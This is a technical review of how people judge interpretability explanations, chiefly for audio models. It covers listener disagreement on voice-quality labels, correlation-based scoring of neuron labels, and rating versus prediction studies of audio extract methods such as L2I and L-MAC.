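People who speak the same language agree much less on how to describe a voice than on what to call a snow leopard. As Kreiman notes in *Labels for Voices*, nobody has validated a shared vocabulary for voice quality, despite many attempts. A few ideas, such as brightness, breathiness, roughness and richness, recur across studies and languages, and people use similar terms for musical instruments. But people who use the same word can apply it to different voices.

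Kreiman and Gerratt (1998), in *Validity of rating scale measures of voice quality*, reanalysed five sets of ratings by expert listeners, mostly of patients with voice disorders. When two experts rated the same voice for roughness, breathiness or severity, they chose the same point on a seven-point scale (or its equivalent on a continuous one) only 21–32% of the time, depending on the data. They agreed least about voices with average ratings between 2.5 and 5.5, choosing the same point 21% of the time, compared with 14% for random answers. Kreiman and Gerratt found no voice that listeners consistently agreed was moderately rough or breathy, so an average rating of 4 reflected disagreement among listeners rather than a shared judgement that the voice was moderately rough.

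The usual reliability statistics can hide this. Cronbach's alpha, for example, estimates how reliable the average of $n$ raters is from the average correlation $\bar r$ between them:

$$\alpha=\frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}.$$

With ten raters and an average correlation between raters of only 0.4, Cronbach's alpha is 0.87, which most researchers would call good. One of the roughness data sets had 30 raters and an alpha of 0.99, although pairs of raters gave exactly the same rating only 32% of the time.

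Kreiman and Gerratt also looked at a task in which listeners rated how similar two voices sounded overall, with no quality named. Exact agreement was no higher on average, at about 25%. However, listeners agreed almost perfectly about some pairs, including pairs in the middle of the scale, which never happened with roughness or breathiness. Kreiman and Gerratt attribute this to the direct comparison of two sounds, which doesn't require listeners to remember what "moderately rough" sounds like. A coherence test has the same advantage, because participants compare new clips with clips they have just heard.

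Listeners can disagree even when they only judge whether a quality is present, rather than rate it on a scale. In *Sources of listener disagreement in voice quality assessment*, Kreiman and Gerratt (2000) played 160 disordered voices to 15 experts and asked whether each voice was "primarily breathy". They asked about roughness in another session. Two listeners gave the same answer for 73.5% of voices on breathiness and 69.5% on roughness, but all 15 agreed that a voice was breathy in only five cases and rough in only three. The five breathy voices were extreme cases in which the vocal folds vibrated barely or not at all.

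Some of the agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The average listener called 38% of the voices breathy, so two listeners answering independently would agree about 53% of the time by chance. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.44 for breathiness and about 0.36 for roughness. Recent work gives similar figures. *The influence of listener experience, measurement scale and speech task* reports average kappas of 0.30 to 0.44, depending on what the speakers said, for a clinical scale that includes roughness and breathiness. Voice specialists agreed slightly less about sentences than inexperienced undergraduates did (0.41 against 0.45). In *Validation of the Acoustic Breathiness Index in Speakers of Finnish Language*, eight raters reached 0.435 on breathiness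 after a ninth, whose own ratings were inconsistent, was excluded. The vocologists heard more breathiness than the other raters.

Even a single overall judgement is imprecise. In *Minimal Detectable Change of Experienced and Novice Listeners’ Ratings of Overall Severity*, Knutson, Sauder and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced and ten novice listeners rate the severity of 50 voices twice on a 100-millimetre line. Differences of less than about 9 millimetres were within measurement error for both groups. This threshold rose to 15 millimetres when experienced listeners rated moderately disordered voices, and an earlier study that Knutson and colleagues cite puts the threshold at 19 millimetres for ratings of strain. They point to some evidence that defining the terms and providing example voices as anchors can help. The anchors have to be plentiful, though, because in an experiment that Kreiman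 and Gerratt describe, listeners agreed well about voices identical to the anchors but much less about voices that fell between them.

Listeners seem to disagree partly because they struggle to pick one property out of a complex sound. Kreiman and Gerratt tested this in 2000 by asking listeners to classify sounds as low-pitched or not. The listeners agreed significantly more about synthetic sounds that differed only in pitch than about natural voices.

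These results limit how well any label for a voice component can score. Suppose that each voice has one correct answer, and that each listener independently gives it with probability $r$. Two listeners then agree with probability $r^2+(1-r)^2$. To match the observed 73.5%, $r$ has to be about 0.84. So even if a component responded only to breathiness, listeners given the label "breathy" would sort voices with about 84% accuracy, though they would do better on extreme clips. Workers in the label test by Diwan and colleagues were right 64.4% of the time, and some of their errors may therefore reflect how people use words rather than bad labels.

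Researchers can separate the two causes with three groups of listeners. One group hears only reference clips, another reads only the label, and the last gets both. If the label group scores low but the clip group scores high, people can recognise the component but the label doesn't convey it. If the group with both scores no higher than the clip group, the label adds nothing listeners can use. Phrases that participants volunteered in the LISE study, such as "deep resonant voice", would be good labels to start with.

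### What confidence and fit ratings leave out

Studies of audio models have mostly asked people for opinions about labels. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on MusicGen, a model that generates music. Some components had obvious names, such as "taiko drums" and "baroque harpsichord". Others sounded consistent but had no standard name, so Singh and colleagues invented descriptions such as "electronic beeps and boops".

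The researchers estimated that listening to ten ten-second clips for each of 655 components would take over 18 hours, not counting the time to name them, so they compared two automatic labelling methods instead. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash listened to a component's ten strongest clips and wrote a label. The second used classifiers from Essentia, an audio-analysis library, to choose tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments.

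Eighty participants judged the labels, 40 for each method, and each participant judged ten components. For each component, they heard three clips, chose the closest of five labels and rated their confidence that it described what the clips had in common. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. Singh and colleagues conclude that tags from classifiers may be more reliable in practice.

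A participant's confidence in a tag is weak evidence that the tag names what the component responds to. All three clips came from the component, so no answer could be wrong, and the five options did not include "none of these". A participant can be completely confident in "electronic music" and be right about all three clips, even if the component responds only to one subgenre of techno. Tags from a fixed list are often broad and familiar, which makes it easy to be confident in them. A broad tag would also fit clips from many other components, but the participants never heard those clips.

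The numbers are also less solid than 400 components suggests. Forty people with ten components each make 400 judgements, which leaves one listener per component, so the study cannot show whether two people would choose the same label. The two groups were different people as well, and some people are more generous with "completely confident" than others. (Singh and colleagues also amplified components and had people listen to the resulting music, but that tests the components and not their names.)

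Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, asked experts instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. To find the clips that best represented each component, they multiplied the component's average activation by the share of the clip during which it was active, since a brief burst of activity may not correspond to any complete sound. One model captioned the four highest-scoring clips, and another summarised the captions as a label.

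Experts listened to the most representative clips of 50 components, wrote their own descriptions and rated the automatic labels on a scale from 0 to 5. The labels averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for the labels the same procedure gave the model's original neurons.

That gap mixes differences in label quality with differences in how coherent the labelled units are. If a neuron's top clips are a dog, a piano and a slammed door, no label will fit them, so the 2.13 may reflect the neurons more than the labels. Faisal and colleagues had also selected their components for coherence before drawing the 50. Experts could name the same neurons and other experts could rate those names, to test the labelling itself. If the human labels also scored about 2, the low score would be due to the neurons.

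The experts' own descriptions are more useful than their ratings because an expert who reads the label "rain on a roof" while listening to a hiss may well start to hear rain. Writing a description first makes them less open to that suggestion. By BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, the experts' descriptions were much closer to the automatic labels for the autoencoder's components (0.92) than for the neurons (0.23). However, the experts judged the labels on the kind of clips that had produced them. Nobody checked whether the labels fitted clips that activated the component more weakly, or whether the component was inactive on other clips that fitted the label.

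### When a label fits every strong example

Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 1,000 images. All ten show animals, but so do 190 of the images on which it doesn't fire. A participant who sees the ten images and the label "animal" will correctly say that the label fits them perfectly. But someone who used the label to predict when the neuron fires would be wrong about 190 of the 200 animal images.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that checking a label against only the strongest examples amounts to measuring recall, the share of firing images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that make the neuron fire. For "animal", recall is $10/10=100\%$ but precision is $10/200=5\%$. Precision alone is no better, because it favours labels that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on all pets, "dog" has perfect precision although it leaves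 out the cats.

Correlation accounts for both kinds of error. Let $a$ be 1 when the neuron fires and $c$ be 1 when the label fits. Then

$$\rho=\frac{P(a=1,c=1)-P(a=1)P(c=1)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c}=\frac{0.01-0.01\times0.2}{0.0995\times0.4}\approx0.20.$$

A narrower label, "flamingo", fits nine of the ten images that make the component fire and two of the others. Its recall is only 90%, so "animal" would score higher on a test that uses the strongest examples. The correlation for "flamingo" is 0.86.

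The nameability test doesn't fully solve this problem. If participants apply the labels correctly, the formula $\tfrac12(1+a-b)$ from the creaky-voice example gives their expected score, where $a$ and $b$ are now the shares of members and foils that fit the label. With random foils, "animal" scores 90% and "flamingo" 95%. The labels seem almost equally good because half of the test images activate the neuron, while only 1% of all images do. The 190 animals that don't activate the neuron, and so show that "animal" is too broad, make up only 19% of the possible foils.

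Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for finding measures with such blind spots. Both start with a correct label, represented as a list of the inputs it fits. The missing-labels test randomly deletes about half of the list, and the extra-labels test adds random inputs to roughly double it. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. For neurons and other units in vision and language models, they count how often each measure's score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

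| Measure | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation on the strongest inputs plus random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of 18 measures passed both checks. On units whose function was already known, correlation was also best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

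The AUROC row applies to nameability because the pair test with random foils has an expected score equal to the AUROC. For rare components, this score barely drops when a label is too broad. If a label fits exactly the ten images on which a neuron fires, and we broaden it to include ten wrong ones, its correlation falls from 1 to 0.70. The pair score falls only from 100% to 99.5%, a difference too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. Foils that fit the label but don't activate the component are a better test of whether the label is too broad.

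Passing the two checks is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. A threshold of 0.001 is also very lenient when people supply the labels, because their mistakes can change a score by far more than that.

### Testing a label on all inputs

Correlation is expensive to measure because people have to judge whether the label fits inputs that have nothing to do with the component. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Testing one label on all of them would cost $600, at $0.004 per answer and three workers per image.

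A random sample is cheaper but contains too few useful images. In the example above, a random sample of 90 images would miss all ten firing images about 39% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which shows some images more often and then gives them less weight. If $p(x)$ is an image's chance of selection in a uniform sample and $q(x)$ its chance in the new one, the estimate from a sample $S$ is

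$$\hat\rho=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the activation and the workers' answer, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image that is 30 times as likely to appear counts for a thirtieth as much, so the oversampling does not itself favour the label.

Ideally, $q$ should be proportional to the size of $\bar a\,\bar c$, but nobody knows $\bar c$ before asking the workers. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the images. Sampling by activation alone needed more images than this but was still much better than uniform sampling. It would suit sounds for which no model like SigLIP exists.

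The other problem is that workers make mistakes, giving the wrong answer 13% of the time in a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk with five neurons that had clear concepts such as "lizard". At that rate, even a correct label for a rare concept scores badly. If a label fits exactly the ten firing images and one worker judges each image, about nine of the ten get a "yes", but so do about 129 of the other 990. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.21, hardly better than "animal" would score with workers who made no mistakes.

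More workers per image help, but a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Bayes' rule takes this into account. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the label fits before anyone has answered, and $\eta$ the error rate. If $k$ of $m$ workers say yes, then

$$P(\text{fits})=\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

With $\eta=0.13$, each yes vote multiplies the odds by $0.87/0.13\approx6.7$ and each no vote divides them by the same amount. If $\beta=0.01$, the odds start at 1 to 99. Two yes votes and one no vote multiply the odds by 6.7 overall, so the probability is about 6%. Three yes votes raise it to about 75%. A majority vote would treat both cases as a definite yes.

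Oikarinen and colleagues tried this rule with two priors, 1% for every image and SigLIP's estimate for each image. The SigLIP version needed about a fifth as many answers as the other methods for the same accuracy. The 1% version did about as well as a majority vote. Most of the reduction in answers therefore came from SigLIP's estimates rather than from Bayes' rule.

In the main study, two workers looked at each of 90 images, which cost $0.72 per label, or $720 for 1,000 labels. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that ordinary methods would cost $108,000 for the same accuracy, 150 times as much. Their sampling reduces the cost by a factor of 30 and their pooling by a further factor of 5. Labelling every image three times would have cost about $600,000.

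The thousand labels came from five methods, each applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, uses SigLIP to choose the concept from a fixed list that best predicts the whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect also chooses from a list, with the help of CLIP. INVERT uses the dataset's own categories. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model write a description based on the strongest images, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can also edit images and test the neuron on them. The average correlations were:

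| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, 1% prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but it used SigLIP to help choose its labels, so a prior from SigLIP may favour it. With the 1% prior, its lead over the next method is only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. Two of the investigators had developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. The ranking is plausible, but it would be more convincing if another group replicated it with a prior that doesn't depend on SigLIP.

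Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the language models did not do better. They suggest that these methods concentrate on the images that activate a neuron most strongly and so produce labels that are too specific. A hypothetical example is the label "white fluffy dog" for a neuron that responds to most dogs. People who check labels against the same kind of images tend to accept labels that are too general. The language models were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and newer ones may write better labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also expect labelling methods that use language models to do better on sparse autoencoder components, which the study did not include.

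All the correlations are low, though they would be somewhat higher without workers' remaining mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.238 accounts for less than 6% of the variation in activation, so a short label for one of these neurons gives only a rough idea of what it does.

The same method could test labels for voice components, but its pooling rule would have to change. The rule assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which is reasonable for lizards but not for breathiness. If each of Kreiman and Gerratt's 15 listeners had been wrong about a random 16% of the voices, they would have split nearly evenly (between six and nine votes for "breathy") on only about 2% of them. Instead, the votes were spread fairly evenly over the whole range, so some voices must divide listeners, each of whom applies their own standard. Three votes for "breathy" from people who all use the word loosely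 are much weaker evidence than the formula implies. A researcher would have to estimate how readily each listener says "breathy", using a set of voices that everyone hears, and let the error rate vary from voice to voice.

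## Rating an explanation versus being able to use it

A label describes a component in general, while other explanations concern a single decision, such as a classifier's answer that a street recording contains a dog. Several methods explain such a decision by playing the part of the recording that supposedly led to it. Their developers have tested these extracts mainly by asking people to rate them, using a scale and software from audio engineering.

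### Three listening-test formats

An opinion score is the average of participants' ratings on a fixed scale, typically from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Telephone engineers developed it to measure how good a connection sounds to its users, and speech researchers now use it for synthetic voices.

MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", is a listening test used to compare systems that noticeably degrade sound, such as audio compression at low data rates. Listeners hear the original recording, labelled as such, and rate several versions side by side from 0 to 100. These include an unlabelled copy of the original (the hidden reference) and a deliberately poor version (the anchor). A listener who gives the hidden reference a low score is probably not paying attention or can't hear the differences, so researchers can discard that listener's ratings.

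An ABX test checks whether listeners can hear a difference between two sounds. They hear A and B, then X, which is a copy of one of them, and say which one it is. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, and would get 12 or more out of 16 right only 3.8% of the time. But a pass shows only that A and B sound different, and that could be because one of them hisses.

All three formats measure properties of the sound itself. MUSHRA works because the original recording defines a perfect score. For an explanation, the equivalent would be a recording of exactly what the classifier relied on, which nobody has because the method is meant to find it. If the explained clip mixes a dog and a siren, using the clean recording of the dog as the reference would test how well the method separates sounds, not whether it found what the classifier relied on.

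When the goal is to separate sounds, listeners' judgement of the result is the right thing to measure, because the separated sound is the product. *SepGen* (2026) presents a system that separates the sounds in a video, and reports a test in which 48 listeners picked the better of two separated sounds. An extract offered as an explanation is evidence about what the classifier computed, which listeners can't hear. If the classifier relied on only the first instant of a bark, the complete bark is the wrong extract.

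### How a decision becomes a sound

Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, build their extracts from a dictionary of spectral patterns, each a fixed mix of frequencies. They learn the patterns $W$ from training recordings by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a recording's spectrogram $X$ (its energy at each frequency and moment) as

$$X\approx WH,\qquad W,H\ge 0.$$

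The matrix $H$ gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. To explain a classifier, a second network reads the classifier's internal layers and produces $H$. Its training has two main aims: $WH$ should reconstruct the sound, and a weighted sum of the pattern strengths should reproduce the classifier's output. If $z_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ over the whole clip and $\theta_{c,k}$ its weight for class $c$, the relevance of the pattern is

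$$r_{k,c}=\frac{z_k\theta_{c,k}}{\max_l|z_l\theta_{c,l}|}.$$

L2I builds its extract from the patterns whose relevance exceeds a threshold, and it takes the relevance scores from an imitation of the classifier. On ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of environmental sound, the imitation's top answer matched the classifier's for only 65.7% of clips. For the other third, the extract explains the classifier's answer using weights that would have produced a different answer.

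L-MAC, from Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, has no dictionary. A decoder reads the classifier's internal layers and outputs a mask $M$, which determines how much of each frequency to keep at each moment. If $f$ is the classifier and $y$ its decision, training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\mathcal L\big(f(M\odot X),y\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\mathcal L\big(f((1-M)\odot X),y\big)+R(M),$$

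where $\mathcal L$ is small when the classifier confidently answers $y$, $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the spectrogram point by point, and $R$ keeps the mask sparse. In other words, the classifier should still give its answer when it receives only the extract, but not when it receives only the remainder.

Paissan and colleagues can then fine-tune the decoder with a penalty, $\lambda_g\|M\odot X-X\|$, that pulls the extract towards the original recording. If they added noise to the recording, they pull the extract towards the clean version instead. This should make extracts sound better whether or not the classifier uses the restored parts.

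L-MAC changes the strength of each frequency but reuses the phase (the alignment of the waves) of the unfiltered recording, which causes audible artefacts. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding parts of SepFormer, a network for separating sounds, which outputs the waveform directly. The mask depends on the classifier's internal layers when the setting $\alpha$ is 1, and only on the input sound when $\alpha$ is 0.

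### What the listeners rated

Parekh and colleagues compared L2I with SLIME, an older method that cuts a recording into blocks and switches them on and off to see which ones matter. Fifteen participants each heard ten street recordings, the classifier's answer for each, and an extract from each method. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each extract corresponded to "the part of input audio associated with the given class". They rated L2I higher for music and dogs, and probably for alert signals, and SLIME higher for machinery impacts. They showed no clear preference for the other classes.

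The sound the classifier named was audible in every recording, so the classifier was always right. Participants could therefore rate an extract by how well it isolated that sound, without considering the classifier. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that understandability is not necessarily related to faithfulness, and they measure faithfulness separately.

In the L-MAC study, Paissan and colleagues had 15 participants rate extracts from nine mixtures, four from L2I's demonstration page and five new ones. They asked nearly the same question but added, "While evaluating, please pay attention to audio quality also." Mancini and colleagues similarly asked 19 participants for a single score, from 1 to 100, for both fit to the predicted class and perceived audio quality.

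A single score that combines fit and quality is ambiguous, because the two parts can't be recovered from the total. Suppose listeners give them equal weight. An extract that deserves 60 for fit and 90 for quality scores 75, while one that deserves 80 for fit and 50 for quality scores 65, so the extract with the worse fit ranks higher.

Asking about fit and quality separately would only partly solve the problem, because listeners would be rating how well the extract fits the class. Suppose a classifier has learned to label a recording "dog" when it contains the jingling of a collar. A faithful extract would contain the jingling, while an unfaithful one might contain a clean bark. Listeners who see the label "dog" will probably rate the bark higher on both fit and quality.

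### Ratings against faithfulness measures

Paissan and colleagues also measured faithfulness by feeding sounds back into the classifier. The table shows how often the classifier was more confident about the extract than about the whole recording, how often it gave both the same label, and how much its output for the class dropped when the extract was removed. They tested it on mixtures of two recordings, like the ones the listeners heard.

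| Method | More confident | Same answer | Drop on removal | Rating, L2I's examples | Rating, new mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 60.6% | 81% | 0.39 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 37.6% | 70% | 0.34 | 59.8 | 66.7 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned more selectively | 45.9% | 74% | 0.37 | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| L2I | 5.0% | 35% | 0.20 | 55.1 | 50.8 |

Among the three versions of L-MAC, the one without fine-tuning was the most faithful on every measure but had the lowest ratings. Paissan and colleagues say that fine-tuning reduces faithfulness only slightly, but on these mixtures the share of extracts that raised the classifier's confidence fell from 60.6% to 37.6%. The ratings differ by only a few points, which could be due to chance given that there were 15 listeners and nine recordings. L2I came last in both ratings and faithfulness, so the two give the same ranking where the gap in the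 table is largest.

Mancini and colleagues' listeners preferred LMAC-TD to the earlier methods when $\alpha$ was 0.75 or 1. At $\alpha=0$, LMAC-TD computes its mask without using the classifier's internal layers, and the classifier influences the mask only through training. Listeners still rated this version about as highly as L-MAC and above L2I, which shows that people can be fairly satisfied with an extract produced this way. The $\alpha=0$ version raised the classifier's confidence for 39.9% of mixtures, compared with 59.5% at $\alpha=0.75$.

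The faithfulness measures aren't neutral either, because L-MAC's training rewards almost exactly what they count, which gives it an advantage over L2I. Two of Paissan and colleagues' other checks are more independent. When they removed the parts of the sound that L-MAC considered most important and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell faster than when they removed random parts. When they randomised the classifier's weights, L-MAC's extracts changed, as they should. The heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method for highlighting important regions, hardly changed.

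Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) added high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy chickens, which gave classifiers a shortcut. When the classifier was given only the audio that each method extracted, its average confidence was 0.15 for L2I and 0.07 for LMAC-TD, so L2I did better. Removing that audio from the recording instead lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.56 for L2I and 0.91 for LMAC-TD, so LMAC-TD did better on this measure.

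Madabushi and colleagues object that such measures don't penalise an extract for containing the planted noise. But if the classifier relies on the noise, the noise is the correct explanation, and the fault is in the classifier. Listeners who rate how well an extract fits "unhealthy chicken" would mark down the extract that reveals this fault.

### Marking the faults before comparing with the model

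Researchers can also ask listeners for their own answer and compare it with the explanation. *XSQ-AST* (Heritage, Resti and colleagues, 2026) did this with SQ-AST, a model that scores synthetic speech from 1 to 5 for overall quality, noisiness, discontinuity, colouration and loudness. The researchers used five methods to compute saliency curves, which show how much each moment supposedly lowered the score. Forty participants marked on a transcribed waveform where the speech sounded wrong, and the researchers correlated the combined marks with each curve.

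The methods based on attention use the weights by which the model's layers combine information from different parts of the input. Raw attention uses these weights directly, while rollout and flow trace them through the layers. The two versions of Grad-CAM use the positive or negative effects of small changes on the score. The median rank correlations were:

| Clips | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Grad-CAM, positive | Grad-CAM, negative |
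|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Overall quality | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Noisiness | −0.23 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Discontinuity | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Colouration | −0.02 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loudness | −0.23 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Rollout, flow and positive Grad-CAM agreed moderately with listeners. Heritage and colleagues suggest that different methods suit different faults, but the 30 clips include only about six per quality, so the order within a row could easily change with new clips. Combining 40 people's marks also hides their disagreements. For individual participants, the probability that a marked moment had higher saliency than an unmarked one was typically 0.67 for rollout, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

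Heritage and colleagues chose the clips by hand, partly because the model's saliency was concentrated in particular places, so the results may be worse on ordinary clips. Some of the agreement might also have a trivial cause, such as neither people nor the model finding faults in silence. Comparing each saliency curve with the loudness of the speech, or with the marks for another clip, would show how much agreement to expect even if the model weren't detecting faults.

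Because the participants made their marks independently, an appealing explanation couldn't persuade them. But their marks show where people hear faults, and the model may have lowered its score for other reasons. All five curves describe the same model, so a researcher who keeps the one that best matches the listeners' marks is choosing the most human-looking curve, which may not be the most faithful. A method could also highlight clicks because they are abrupt, whatever the model does with them. Agreement between a curve and the marks is therefore evidence of shared judgement, and only indirect evidence that the curve is faithful to the model.

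Changing the sound gives more direct evidence of faithfulness. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) describes a test that replaces either the most salient or the least salient moments with noise and compares the detector's error rates. For SQ-AST, a researcher could replace the highlighted moments with clean speech. If the saliency is faithful, the predicted score should rise more than it does after equally long replacements elsewhere. Human marks would then show whether the model lowers its score for the faults that bother people.

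### Predicting a model and catching its errors

An explanation might also help someone predict what the model will do or notice when it is wrong. Vision researchers have tested both. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants, on four ways of explaining image classifiers. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If half of the predictions are correct, that amounts to 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance.

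Kim and colleagues' main task made it harder for participants to simply agree with the explanation they were shown. Participants saw heatmaps for four possible predictions about a photograph, with the predictions' names hidden, and picked the correct one. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they were right 71.2% of the time when the model had classified the photograph correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not. Guessing would give 25%.

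However, participants were right 53.6% of the time when asked which class the *model* had picked for the misclassified photographs. They could evidently learn something about the model's answer from the heatmaps, but almost nothing about whether that answer was wrong. People need more from an explanation to catch errors than to predict the model's answer.

Participants also rated their own understanding on a five-point scale. The average was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

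Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that Kim and colleagues simplified the more complicated explanations, which makes the comparison between methods unfair. For one method, a decision tree with up to ten steps, participants saw the model's earlier decisions and had to make only the last two themselves. Colin, Fel and colleagues also point out that showing an explanation during a test can reveal the model's answer. For example, if an audio extract played one beep for "dog" and two for "cat", listeners could predict the model's answers perfectly without learning how it reached them.

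Their own experiment, with 1,150 participants, therefore removed the explanations before testing. Participants studied 15 images in three rounds, with the model's answers and heatmaps, and after each round predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training images is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{trained with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{trained without them})}.$$

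One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. It misclassified half of the photographs, so participants who predicted its answers by recognising the animal would score 50%. After the last round, those who had trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. On a task with leaves from two plant families, the best methods raised participants' accuracy by about 13% in relative terms. On photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six methods helped.

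Colin and colleagues think the fox task failed because a heatmap shows which part of an image matters but not what about it matters. If the ears are highlighted for both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classification depends on their size, shape or colour. Audio extracts could fail in the same way. If a classifier tells two engines apart, every extract might contain the engine sound, and the listener would have to guess which quality of it matters.

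Methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful in these experiments, and if anything slightly less so. The methods also differed in how their heatmaps looked, so this doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness on its own. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a particular section contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the section, overlapping its true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, still with heatmaps.

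Average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but the drop at 70% was clear. Faithfulness helped people in this task, but it was not enough by itself. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the right pattern afterwards.

Participants also rated the explanations, and their ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were completely correct. This isn't surprising at 70% and 55% correctness, where there was little real variation in skill for the ratings to reflect. Guessing on 20 questions would produce a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 11 points, and the actual standard deviations were about 13 points. At 85% correctness the standard deviation was 18 points, so some participants had clearly learned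 more than others, but their ratings still weren't related to their accuracy, though a group of 51 is small for detecting a correlation. The dependence on complete correctness is a serious problem for rating studies, because users of real explanations usually can't know whether they are completely correct.

None of the studies of L2I, L-MAC or LMAC-TD included a prediction test, but one could be based on the jingling collar. Participants would hear 15 recordings with the classifier's answers, and half of the participants would also hear the extracts. Everyone would then predict the classifier's answers for new recordings without extracts. Half of the new recordings would have conflicting cues, with either a bark but no jingling collar or a jingling collar but no bark. Participants who listen for barking would score 50%, and those who have learned about the collar could score 100%. Extracts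 with a clean bark might get the highest ratings in a rating study, but people who relied on them would still score 50% on this test.

### When ratings are the right measure

Ratings need no training phase and no recordings with known answers, and one participant can compare several methods in a few minutes. But the difference in cost is smaller than researchers often assume. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study with 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one method on one task costs $50. Kim and colleagues say the greater obstacle is the time and expertise needed to design the study.

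A stronger argument for ratings is that many explanations are meant for people with no technical training. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to almost everyone. If a home alarm goes off because it detected breaking glass, an audio extract too distorted for the owner to recognise the glass is also useless, and a rating study will quickly show this. People's preferences also affect whether they use a system. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would give up explanations only for a more accurate model, requiring an average gain of 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 in high-risk ones.

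Ratings can also support a test that has correct answers. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that people who chose among classes for a bird were more confident when right (2.95 on a four-point scale) than when wrong (2.32). They rated their confidence in an answer that could be wrong, unlike the listeners who rated their confidence in labels for music components.

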